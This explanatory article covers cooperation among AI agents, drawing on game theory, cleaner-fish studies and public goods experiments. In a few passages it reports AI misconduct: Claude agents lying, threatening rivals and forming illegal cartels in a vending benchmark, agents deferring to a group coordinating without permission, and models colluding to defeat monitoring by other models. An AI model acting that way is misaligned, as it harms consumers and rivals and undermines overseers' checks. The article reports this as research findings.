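# Social skills in machine intelligence: trust, reputation and punishment among AI agents

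## Why capable agents can fail to cooperate

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for somebody, such as writing code, booking a table or bidding for a used car. Most current agents are language-model agents, in which a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text) picks the actions, usually with tools and some memory. As people and firms hand more work to agents, these agents increasingly encounter others that work for someone else. A young field called cooperative AI studies whether they deal honestly, fight or cheat one another. It borrows heavily from biology, economics and psychology, where researchers have studied the same question in animals and people for decades.

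Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small example. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a week-long classified-ads market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office and let Claude agents do all the trading. An agent working for an employee called Celine offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed some repair for about $75. An agent working for Rowan, who had asked it to bargain in the voice of a cowboy down on his luck, brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent suggested $65 and Rowan's agent accepted. The experiment did not allow either agent to go back to its human for approval.

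Rowan's agent could not look at the bicycle, so it had to trust the description. To trust is to depend on another's conduct in the expectation that it will be good. Reputation, which is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches those who have not dealt with it, mattered too. Another participant, Mark, told Claude that his trading partners would be coworkers and that he wanted them to think of him as nice. If Celine's agent had hidden a cracked frame, Rowan would have found out when the two colleagues met for the handover, and could have refused to pay or complained to their coworkers. Either response would have been a punishment (or sanction), a loss that one party imposes on another because of its conduct. Finding out requires monitoring, which means observing conduct closely enough to notice a breach and know who committed it.

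Monitoring was the weak spot. In a parallel run, with a weaker Claude model selling, the same bicycle went to the same buyer for $38. Nobody broke a promise there. But across the experiment people with the weaker model got worse prices and did not notice: participants put the fairness of its deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle, against 4.05 for the stronger model. People who cannot tell that their agent has bargained badly will hardly be able to tell that another agent has cheated it. (The market was also a friendly one. Everybody in it was a volunteer from the same company, trying out their employer's own product with a $100 budget from Anthropic.)

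The office provided nearly all the protection in this market, and the agents would not have had it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents in markets as usually having "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

### A single meeting

Suppose that the two agents are strangers who trade by post, once, and that each must send its half before the other's arrives. The seller can ship the bicycle it described or a wreck. The buyer can pay properly or send a cheque that will bounce. Call honest conduct cooperating and cheating defecting, and give the four outcomes the values that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use to test how language models behave in games of this kind:

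| | Buyer cooperates | Buyer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller cooperates** | 2 each | seller 0, buyer 3 |
| **Seller defects** | seller 3, buyer 0 | 1 each |

If the buyer pays, the seller earns 3 by shipping a wreck and 2 by shipping the genuine item. If the buyer cheats, the seller earns 1 by shipping a wreck and nothing by shipping the genuine item. Defecting earns the seller 1 more whatever the buyer does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The buyer faces the same payoffs, so both defect and end up with 1 each, though each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

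This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if none do. In the table, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so the pair gains overall.

The argument holds even if neither agent is stupid or wicked. A cleverer agent would reach the same conclusion faster. Loyalty to the user does not help either, since an agent that cares only about Rowan's interests should prefer Rowan to have 3. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026), a research project on this problem, starts from the observation that agents can each serve their own user faithfully and still together produce results that no user wanted, much as drivers acting in good faith produce traffic jams.

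One possible way out of the prisoner's dilemma suits machines better than people, because two agents that run on the same model are close to being copies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes how such an agent might conclude that its opponent will choose whatever it chooses. That leaves only two outcomes, 2 each if both cooperate or 1 each if both defect, so it should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983, and decision theorists still disagree about it. The usual objection is that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting still earns 1 more whatever the other does. Even if the argument is sound, it covers only agents similar enough for one's choice to be evidence of the other's, and two agents from rival companies with opposite instructions are unlikely to be that similar.

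### Many meetings

The dilemma is less severe if the two agents expect to meet again. Suppose another round follows each one with probability δ, and each agent cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates with it again.

An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2 now, 2 more with probability δ, 2 more with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now takes 3 once. From then on it gets 1 in every round that happens, worth δ/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperating therefore pays when

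2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, that is, δ ≥ 1/2. Cheating gains the agent 1 today and loses it 1 in every later round, so cheating is no longer better once the agent expects at least one later round on average. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and cheating 12. At δ = 0.25, cheating is worth more, about 3.3 compared with 2.7. The threshold rises with the lone defector's payoff, and would be 2/3 if that payoff were 4 instead of 3.

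Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. The rule above is its harshest form, and it is brittle because a single misunderstanding permanently ends a good relationship. The best-known gentler version is tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It did very well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

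Tewolde and colleagues call it crucial that neither side knows which round is the last. In a known last round, neither agent has future cooperation to lose, so both defect as they would in a single meeting. Cooperating in the round before would then bring no reward in the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A high δ doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because if both agents expect the other to defect forever, defecting forever is still each one's best reply. Repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested agents, but something else has to get it started.

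The threshold also rests on three assumptions: the agent recognises its partner when they meet again, it sees what the partner did, and the future matters to it. Most of these hold for people in a village or an office, but they often fail for software. A user can start a fresh copy of an agent under a new name in seconds, and an agent without lasting memory cannot hold a grudge or return a favour. A breach may happen on a server that the injured party cannot inspect. An agent whose job ends with a single sale effectively has a δ of zero, unless the consequences fall on its owner and the owner's interests shape what it does. Most of the work on reputation, monitoring and punishment can be understood as an attempt to restore whichever of these conditions is missing.

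### A field built around one machine at a time

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that AI researchers had mostly worked on the intelligence of individual agents and given too little attention to social intelligence, the ability of groups to cooperate on the problems they face. Dafoe and five co-authors repeated the case in *Nature* in 2021. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with Kate Larson about co-operative AI*, Larson, a computer scientist and one of the five, traces this focus on individual agents to the 1950s. She says the standard picture is of an agent that senses its environment and makes decisions, with nobody else in that environment. She thinks it made sense at the time to begin with this simplest case, because learning, communicating and deciding were hard enough for one machine.

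When researchers put several agents together, they favored games that one side wins and the other loses, such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure this preference by using keywords to sort multi-agent papers and then counting citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers, about 10 to 15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. Dafoe and colleagues call the keyword method a rough proxy, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is wide.

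Researchers had a good technical reason to focus on two-player games of pure conflict. In these games, a designer can compute a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, and so can largely ignore the opponent. For the same reason, such games teach nothing about cooperation. They are also unusual. Two players with two options each can rank the outcomes in ways that produce 144 distinct games, and in the great majority of these the players have some interest in common. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) argued that the "solipsistic view of agency" also holds back the study of intelligence, since natural intelligence developed in networks of interacting creatures.

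Recent evidence suggests that developers do little testing of how models behave with other agents. Tewolde and colleagues examined public leaderboards for language models and found that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks tracked there in April 2026 dealt with multi-agent systems. One was Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business. They describe the other as knowledge benchmarks on finance, which does not sound like a test of conduct. System cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a new model, also contained few multi-agent tests in August 2026. In Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist could name only a competitive version of the vending test, called Vending Bench Arena, and some basic multi-agent tests in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

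The foundation exists to promote this research and has an interest in calling it neglected, though anyone can check the cards. The two counts show a fairly narrow gap, in the tests that companies use to compare and release their models. Researchers have studied language models in social dilemmas, and one of the main machine-learning conferences hosted a contest on them in 2024. Official interest has also grown. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) drew up a framework for the Australian government on agents that operate across organisational boundaries. "Neglected" was a fair description of the field in 2020, but in 2026 it fits the release tests much better than the research.

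### Will general ability take care of it?

Cooperation may not need separate attention. An agent that can predict what others will do, explain itself clearly and plan ahead already has most of the skills it needs to cooperate, and models improve at all of these every few months. Developers also have a financial incentive to make agents cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents to collaborate instead of relying on elaborate prompts, and cited job advertisements at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) reports that Larson and her colleagues thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research.

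Who is right depends on the kind of failure. The most useful distinction comes from Hammond and colleagues, who sort failures by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two versions of GPT-3.5, already an old model by then. They trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Although both had the goal of letting the ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. The optimists have a strong case that better communication and better reasoning about others should make such failures rarer, except when there is no time to talk. Hammond and colleagues largely accept this.

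Conflict, in this sense, is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It covers any outcome where someone could have done better without making anyone else worse off. Examples include war and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. An everyday example is an automated assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This works for the user if only one assistant does it, but if everybody's assistant does it, nobody can get a table.

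Greater general ability may not make agents more cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues cite several studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less, and in their own single-meeting games recent models of every type defected throughout. Defecting is the best strategy in those games, so the result does not show that the models lack a skill, and the same models cooperated far more under rules that rewarded cooperation. In Anthropic's own tests of groups of agents, newer models did better on some tasks, but Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily more coordinated. The training that Epoch AI expected may not address this problem either. Anderson reports that, as far as is publicly known, developers have so far trained agents to work under another agent that assigns the tasks. Because such a team has one employer and one goal, this training gives agents little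 practice in anything beyond avoiding miscoordination.

Agents can also collude, cooperating well with each other but harming other people. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing software from 2017 onwards. Hammond and colleagues report research that found margins rose by 28% after adoption in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The researchers inferred that the programs had learned to keep prices high. The programs were far simpler than a language model, and they may have learned to collude without being told to.

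The calculation for repeated meetings also applies to the two petrol stations. Here cooperating means keeping the price up and defecting means undercutting the neighbour. With the same payoffs, the cartel holds whenever δ is at least 1/2. The motorists who pay the higher price are not players in the game. Everything that helps honest traders rely on each other (recognising partners, seeing what they do, expecting to meet again) helps a cartel just as much. It could also help AI agents cooperate when people want them to act independently. Several methods for keeping AI systems safe use one model to check another's work, and they fail if the two models collude.

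Developers cannot simply train agents to be more cooperative. Anderson describes problems both from training agents to defer to other agents and from training them to resist. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from other agents made them more willing to defer to a group that was coordinating without permission. Anthropic trained Claude to stand up to hostile agents, and in Vending Bench Arena it began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Claude Opus 4.8.

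## Cleaner fish and their clients

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*) is a reef fish about as long as a finger that eats parasites off the skin of other fish. Cleaners live alone or in pairs in small territories called cleaning stations. Other fish, which biologists call clients, swim up to the station and often spread their fins to invite an inspection. Bshary and Noë report 800 to 3,000 interactions per cleaner per day in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics*. Both sides usually gain, since the cleaner gets a meal and clients with access to a cleaner grow larger and are less anaemic.

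The trouble is that cleaners would rather eat the client's mucus, the protective layer over its skin and scales. A client that loses mucus gives a short jolt, which researchers count as a sign of cheating. Every visit therefore tempts the cleaner much as a single meeting tempts a player in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the temptation is one-sided. Most clients do not eat fish and have no way to cheat a cleaner in return, so tit-for-tat is no use to them. (A few clients are predators that could eat the cleaner, and cleaners almost always treat those well.)

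### Leaving and chasing

A client's response to a bite depends on how far the client roams. Visitors, which range over several cleaning stations, swim off and go to another station next time. This is partner choice, which means rewarding good partners with further dealings and leaving bad ones. Residents have only one station within reach, so they punish the cleaner by chasing it.

Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested whether either response makes cleaners behave better. They caught 24 cleaners off Lizard Island on the Great Barrier Reef and replaced the clients with Plexiglas plates on levers. Prawn, which cleaners prefer to fish flakes, stood in for mucus, and the flakes stood in for parasites. At the start, prawn made up 91% of the first seven items the cleaners ate.

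Each fish then had six training sessions. For eight fish, the plate moved away whenever they ate prawn. For another eight, the plate chased them around the tank for a second or two. The last eight ate without consequences. In the final test, no plate reacted to what the fish ate, so any restraint had to come from what they had learned. The eight fish that had faced no consequences now ate only prawn until it ran out. All eight of the chased fish ate less prawn than before, as did seven of the eight whose plate had moved away.

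However, the two treatments overlapped, because the chasing plate also left once the fish had eaten a second piece of prawn, so the chased fish lost food too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a client's reaction can teach a cleaner restraint, but weaker evidence that chasing alone would. Bshary and Grutter thought the fish learned quickly because they get this kind of feedback thousands of times a day on the reef. Young cleaners can also learn restraint by watching others. In *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, juveniles ate more against their preference after watching adults lose model clients by cheating.

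Bshary and Noë describe a client species, a pufferfish, that swims too slowly to escape cleaners. These pufferfish jolted at almost every touch from an adult cleaner, which suggests that the cleaners were eating mucus and hardly any parasites. The pufferfish avoid adult cleaners and get bitten when they stray within reach.

Being able to leave does not guarantee good service either. Cleaners take more mucus from visitors whose mucus is better, even though those visitors could go elsewhere. Simple supply and demand also fails to predict how cleaners behave. When researchers removed almost half the cleaners from a reef, the rest should have been able to bite more often. They did shift from residents towards visitors, but clients jolted no more than before, which suggests that they were not bitten more often.

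One reason may be that a client's readiness to leave changes with its parasite load. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* models a client that can swim off after any bite. A heavily infested client has a lot to gain by staying. As the cleaner removes parasites, a last bite of mucus becomes more tempting because the client has less food left to offer, but the client also has less reason to stay if bitten.

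### Behaving well in front of others

A waiting client can watch how the cleaner treats the client ahead of it. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Bshary and Grutter tested whether clients use this information and whether cleaners respond to being watched. They put a client in the middle of a tank, with a cleaner behind a one-way mirror on each side. One cleaner was feeding peacefully from a model client, and the other was mostly ignoring its model. The clients spent significantly more than half their time near the feeding cleaner. They tested 14 clients in each of two years and got the same result both times.

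To test the cleaners, the researchers again used plates, each with two flakes and two pieces of prawn. A fish could eat the flakes freely, but eating a piece of prawn made the plate disappear. With one plate, a fish could therefore get at most three items, by eating both flakes before any prawn. Twelve fish also faced a pair of plates that behaved like a client and an onlooker. If a fish cheated by eating prawn from the first plate, both plates disappeared, so it still got three items at most. If it ate only the two flakes there, it could eat three more items from the second plate, for a total of five. For another twelve fish, the two plates came and went independently.

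The fish with an onlooker plate ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 out of 20 trials, compared with 1.5 for the others. Even with an onlooker plate, the typical fish failed to hold back in most trials.

Neither half of this study is conclusive. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* points out that the clients may have been avoiding a cleaner they knew nothing about. The cleaners may have solved a feeding puzzle that had little to do with being watched.

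Bshary's group later repeated the work with live fish in every role. Among ten pairs of a cleaner and a parasitised client, bystanders spent less time near the pairs in which the client jolted more (a correlation of −0.74). They appeared to go by the number of jolts, regardless of how long the cleaner had been working, so they kept away from the busiest cleaners, the opposite of what the plate study would suggest. This makes sense on a reef, where a bystander often sees only the end of an inspection and cannot work out the rate of jolts.

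The evidence on the cleaners held up better. In 15 new pairs, when the cleaner could see a bystander, the client jolted less often and a smaller share of the cleaner's touches caused a jolt. The cleaner worked for about as long either way. The cleaners adjusted immediately, so they had not learned this during the experiment.

A cleaner's reputation, if that is the right word, is very simple. A client watches the cleaner and then decides, so it does not need to remember anything or hear about the cleaner from another fish. The client also acts purely for itself, because picking a well-behaved cleaner gets it a better cleaning straight away. In the theory of reputation, by contrast, helpers typically give something up to reward those who have helped others. The cleaner gives up some mucus now for the chance of another client. Bshary observed that some cleaners exploit being watched by giving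 small residents a kind of massage with their fins, apparently to attract larger visitors, which they then bite.

### Males that punish their partners

Male cleaners have harems, and according to *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior* a male usually cleans alongside the largest of his females. When two cleaners work on the same client, the first to bite gets the mucus, but both lose the client when it leaves. If the female's bite drives the client away, the male, who is bigger, often chases her.

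A male cleaner fish that chases a female for biting a client can get more food as a result, though he appears to be defending the client. Raihani explained in *Reluctant hero?* (2010) that "the male's dinner leaves if the female cheats". In *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (2010), Raihani, Grutter and Bshary gave eight pairs a plate of prawn and flakes, removed it as soon as either fish ate prawn, and brought it back 60 seconds later. Males chased females more often when the female had caused the plate to be removed. After a chase, females were less likely to eat prawn when the plate came back, and all eight ate more flakes for each piece of prawn. The plate therefore stayed longer and the males ate more. When a partition prevented the male from chasing, females that had cheated once were just as likely to do it again, and the males gained nothing.

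Suppose that chasing the female takes the male *k* in effort, that a client which stays is worth *v* to him in food, and that the chase lowers the chance of her driving off each of the next *n* clients by *p*. The male gains from chasing when *npv* > *k*. This condition doesn't include the client's loss or the good of cleaners in general, so the male needs no concern for the group. Clients benefit as a side effect, since a pair usually gives better service than a female working alone. There is also no problem of second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave punishment to others, because a male that left the chasing to others would lose food.

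The benefit has to come quickly, though. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2012), in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*, found that harsher chasing made a female less likely to cheat a minute later, but found no effect by the next trial, 30 to 60 minutes on. Even a brief effect may be enough on a reef. A cleaner that has 800 to 3,000 interactions in, say, a twelve-hour day starts a new one every 15 to 55 seconds, so a minute of better behaviour covers the next client and perhaps several more.

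The same study found that females cooperated more with a strange male than with their usual partner, and that the strangers chased them more. This suggests that females cooperate out of fear of the male, since friendship or the prospect of a long relationship would predict the opposite. Males may also chase females to suppress potential rivals, as well as to get more food. Females that outgrow the male can change sex and compete with him, and males are more aggressive towards females close to their own size.

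Females also seem to notice whether the male can see them. In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021) tested 12 pairs, placing the male behind either a clear or an opaque partition while the female fed. Females ate an average of 4.5 flakes before taking prawn when the male was visible and 3.6 when he was not. The difference was largest among females with the most punitive partners. A second experiment, which let females choose where to feed, was less convincing because they preferred to feed out of sight at first but later reversed that preference.

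Males punished females that had cheated early whether or not the males had been able to watch, perhaps because something in the female's behaviour afterwards gave her away. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that such signs would often go unnoticed on a busy reef, where partners may be apart for longer and new clients keep arriving.

### Cleaners that never learned

Not all cleaners behave like this. In 2009 a four-month project at Lizard Island failed to reproduce the plate results. Wismer, Pinto and colleagues, in *Variation in Cleaner Wrasse Cooperation and Cognition*, suspected that the fish's habitat explained the failure. The earlier studies had used cleaners from long continuous reefs, while the 2009 fish came from patches of reef 1 to 15 metres across, separated by open sand. The researchers repeated the tests with ten females from each habitat.

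The fish from the continuous reef behaved as published work predicted. The fish from the patches ate prawn more often than chance would predict, and they did not improve when a second plate was "watching". Most also failed to learn within 200 trials to serve a plate that would leave before one that would wait. Tests of boldness and aggression did not explain the difference. Juveniles from the two habitats did about equally well, and better than the patch adults, which suggests that the difference comes from experience rather than inborn ability. Wismer and colleagues describe the patches as a socially simple environment and suggest that learning how to treat different clients may not be worth the effort there.

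This is some of the most informative evidence on cleaners because it shows that the checks depend on conditions and are not simply built into the species. The findings may therefore not generalise far, especially since most of these experiments used between eight and a few dozen fish, many took place at one island, and Redouan Bshary is an author on nearly all of them.

### Policing and sharing in other species

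In many bees, wasps and ants, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and other workers eat these eggs. The biologists Francis Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers compared species and found that fewer workers try to lay where this policing is more effective. The workers that eat the eggs benefit through kinship. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness is 1/4 to the queen's sons but only 1/8 to a half-sister's sons, so eating a half-sister's egg makes room for a closer relative. Unlike the male cleaner, the worker does not have to survive to benefit.

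Among pigtailed macaques, a few high-ranking males act more like police, breaking up fights between other monkeys. In work published in 2006, Jessica Flack and colleagues temporarily removed such males from a captive group. Conflict increased, and the remaining monkeys groomed and played with fewer partners. The whole group benefits from this policing. It carries little risk for these males because few monkeys dare to fight back, which helps explain how the behaviour could persist without every monkey that benefits having to contribute.

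Vampire bats share food with little or no visible punishment. A bat can starve after two or three nights without blood, and roostmates that have fed will regurgitate some for it. Gerald Wilkinson described this sharing in the 1980s. In later experiments with captive bats, he and Gerald Carter found that the amount a bat gave another depended more on how much it had received from that bat than on whether the two were related.

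### How rare is reciprocity?

The bats are a favourite example partly because there are few others. In a 2009 review in *Nature*, the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock argued that firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies is rare, and that many supposed cases between unrelated animals have simpler explanations. Both animals may gain at once, or one may be manipulating or coercing the other. Much of the remaining cooperation is between relatives, and helping a relative spreads the helper's genes. Bshary and Grutter also conceded at the start of their 2005 paper that few examples of cooperation within a species fit the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that researchers knew of none between species.

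Reciprocity may not explain why zebra finches cooperate. In one laboratory study, birds cooperated more with their usual partner than with a stranger in what was meant to be a prisoner's dilemma. But as Raihani and colleagues point out in their 2012 paper, zebra finch pairs raise chicks together and single parents mostly fail, so a bird that harms its mate also harms itself. Once that harm is counted, cooperating may be the best choice whatever the partner does, in which case the game is not a prisoner's dilemma and the birds can cooperate without reciprocity.

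Defenders of reciprocity reasonably answer that the sceptics are looking for too exact a version of it. Wismer and colleagues note that primatologists had already given up on finding monkeys that keep a precise tally of favours. One alternative is that an animal helps partners it likes, and comes to like those that have treated it well. Partners could then go for months without visibly repaying any single favour. This looser form of reciprocity is much harder to test, and Wismer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet tested it experimentally.

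Seeing few chases in the field is also poor evidence against punishment. An effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so observers will see few chases where the threat works best. Experiments that remove the threat, such as by placing a partition between male and female cleaners, are a better test. Bshary and Grutter concluded from their experiments with trained fish that most vertebrates probably have the mental abilities needed to leave or chase a partner that cheats.

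Bshary and Noë disagree even about whether a cleaner is cheating when it takes a bite of mucus. Noë thinks it is bargaining. The cleaner will work only if it can have some mucus, and the client can accept those terms or go elsewhere. Bshary replies that a client that swims off after a bite has had a bad experience and is not negotiating, and that without some control over them, cleaners would become parasites, as they seem to be for pufferfish.

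The sceptics are probably right about tit-for-tat between equals, which is hard to find outside the laboratory. Their argument is much weaker against partner choice and against punishment that benefits the punisher. A client that leaves a cheating cleaner and a male cleaner that chases a cheating female are both better off within minutes, without having to trust that anyone will return a favour.

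## Fines in public goods experiments

A male cleaner fish that punishes his partner by chasing gets more food within minutes, but people often punish for much less personal gain. Someone who confronts a neighbour for dumping rubbish risks an argument, while the whole street benefits from the cleaner pavement. Economists study such situations with the public goods game, in which the experimenter multiplies the players' contributions and divides the result equally among the group. Many versions let players fine one another afterwards, and researchers have since run the same game with AI agents.

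Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a common version. Four strangers sit at computers, and each receives 20 tokens that are worth real money. They decide simultaneously how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who put in nothing. A player who contributes *g* tokens to a total of *G* therefore earns

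20 − *g* + 0.4*G*.

Each contributed token brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, who therefore always does better by keeping it. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps the original 20. A lone free rider, who benefits from the others' contributions without making one, keeps 20 tokens and receives 24 from the project, for a total of 44, while the other three earn 24 each.

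The players then see what everybody contributed and can fine each other. Each token a player spends on a fine takes three tokens from the target. The free rider gained 12 tokens by not contributing, so the others must spend more than 4 in total to make free riding unprofitable. If they spend 5, the free rider loses 15 and ends with 29, less than the 32 that contributing would have earned.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used the same one-for-three price in an influential experiment published in 2002. Fines worked differently in their earlier study, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), where each penalty point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4 and ten cost 30. Three points would take 13.2 tokens from a free rider who had earned 44, which is enough to deter. One player would pay 4 tokens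 to impose all three points, while three players who imposed one each would pay 3 in total, so sharing the punishment was slightly cheaper.

### Contributions with and without fines

Fehr and Gächter ran the 2000 study with 112 students in Zurich, who played ten rounds with fines and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four throughout a set of ten rounds, while others joined a new random group every round. About half the sessions began with fines and the others without. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

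| | No fines, all rounds | No fines, last round | Fines, all rounds | Fines, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New group every round** | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| **Same group throughout** | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

If all players were selfish and knew that the others were too, these numbers would all be zero. A selfish player would not pay to fine anyone in the last round, so nobody would contribute in that round, and the same reasoning would then apply to each earlier round, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. But the students fined each other heavily. In the groups that stayed together, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 points in fines, losing about two thirds of that round's earnings. Players in these groups who were fined for giving less than everything raised their contribution in the next round 89%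 of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

The threat of fines also raised contributions before anyone had been fined. Six groups played without fines first, and contributions in all six jumped in the first round in which fines were possible. In one group, all four members contributed zero in the last round without fines and 20 in the last round with them.

Reputation cannot explain this result, because the computer listed the other players' contributions in random order each round. A player could see that somebody had free ridden but could not tell whether it was the same person as last time. Repeated dealings may explain part of it, since the fixed groups contributed more. But fines also raised contributions in groups that changed every round. They did so again in two further sessions, reported in a longer version of the same paper (Fehr and Gächter 1999), in which no two players met more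 than once.

Anger seems to be a large part of why people pay to punish free riders. In the longer version, 33 students who had not played the game imagined running into a free rider who gave 2 when the others gave between 14 and 18. They rated their anger at a median of 6 out of 7. When the others gave only 3 to 7, the median was 4. The meeting was imaginary, but the ratings match how players behaved, since larger shortfalls brought larger fines. Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak later kept players from learning about their fines until the session had ended. People still paid to punish, though they were very unlikely to have been trying to teach the free riders a lesson for the next round.

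### Who pays for the fine?

A fine benefits people who did not pay for it. Suppose that one of the three contributors, Ana, pays the 5 tokens alone. She ends the round with 19 tokens while the other two have 24. If the free rider now contributes, each of the three earns 32 in the next round instead of 24, a gain of 8. Ana is then 3 tokens better off overall than if nobody had paid for a fine, and the other two are 8 better off. All three want the free rider fined, but each would rather somebody else paid for it. If the group breaks up after the first round, Ana loses her 5 tokens and gains nothing.

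The two who leave the fine to Ana are second-order free riders. In a small group that stays together, this problem is milder than ordinary free riding, because Ana still gains by fining when nobody else will. It gets worse as the group grows. Suppose a group has 40 members and a contributed token is still worth 1.6 to everybody together, and so 0.04 to each person. A lone free rider now gains 19.2 tokens, and a fine large enough to deter that person costs Ana 7. But one person's free riding costs each of the others only 0.8 tokens a round, so Ana would need that person to contribute for nine rounds to get her money back.

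Evolutionary theorists such as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have pointed out how punishers might still survive. A contributor loses 12 tokens compared with a free rider in every round, however well everyone else behaves, but a punisher loses money compared with a second-order free rider only when there is somebody to punish. If that happens once in 20 rounds, the 5 tokens Ana pays to fine someone cost her an average of a quarter of a token per round. This small disadvantage might not matter much if groups with punishers do better than groups without them, or if people tend to copy what most others do. The argument assumes that the group already cooperates at a high level, so it does not explain how the first few punishers survived when most people were free riders.

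In the laboratory, second-order free riding is less common than the theory suggests. More than four in five players in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment punished at least once in six rounds, though they never met the same person twice. Uncooperative people punish too. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports an experiment that measured people's willingness to match others' contributions separately, before the game with fines. People who would not match others punished about as much as people who would, which is hypocritical but spreads the cost of enforcement more widely. Many experiments had seemed to show that cooperative players did all the punishing, but the paper points out a flaw in that evidence. A person who is willing to match others' contributions but expects them to give nothing will also give nothing, and will look like a free rider in the data.

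### Fines for the wrong people

Most of the early experiments took place in Western Europe and the United States. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, choosing students of similar age and background who mostly did not know each other. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with fines and ten without. The table gives average contributions in six of the cities, ordered from least to most antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

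| | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Copenhagen** | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| **Istanbul** | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston without fines, but far less with them. Willingness to punish free riders differed only a little between cities. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens to fine someone who had given at least 11 tokens less than they had. A free rider fined by three such players would lose about 25 tokens, double the 12 gained by free riding. The cities differed much more in how often players fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had. In some cities, players fined these people as harshly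 as free riders. Across the 16 cities, this antisocial punishment correlated strongly with lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90).

Revenge is the most likely motive for much of the antisocial punishment. Players did not learn who had fined them, but a low contributor could guess that it was a high contributor. Players who had just been fined spent more on antisocial punishment in the next round, though this effect was strong in only seven of the cities and weak or absent in the rest. Other motives probably contributed. A player who spends one token to take three from someone gains two tokens relative to that person, so a player who mainly wants to beat the others has a reason to fine anybody. Some players may also have fined fairly generous people to push them to give even more.

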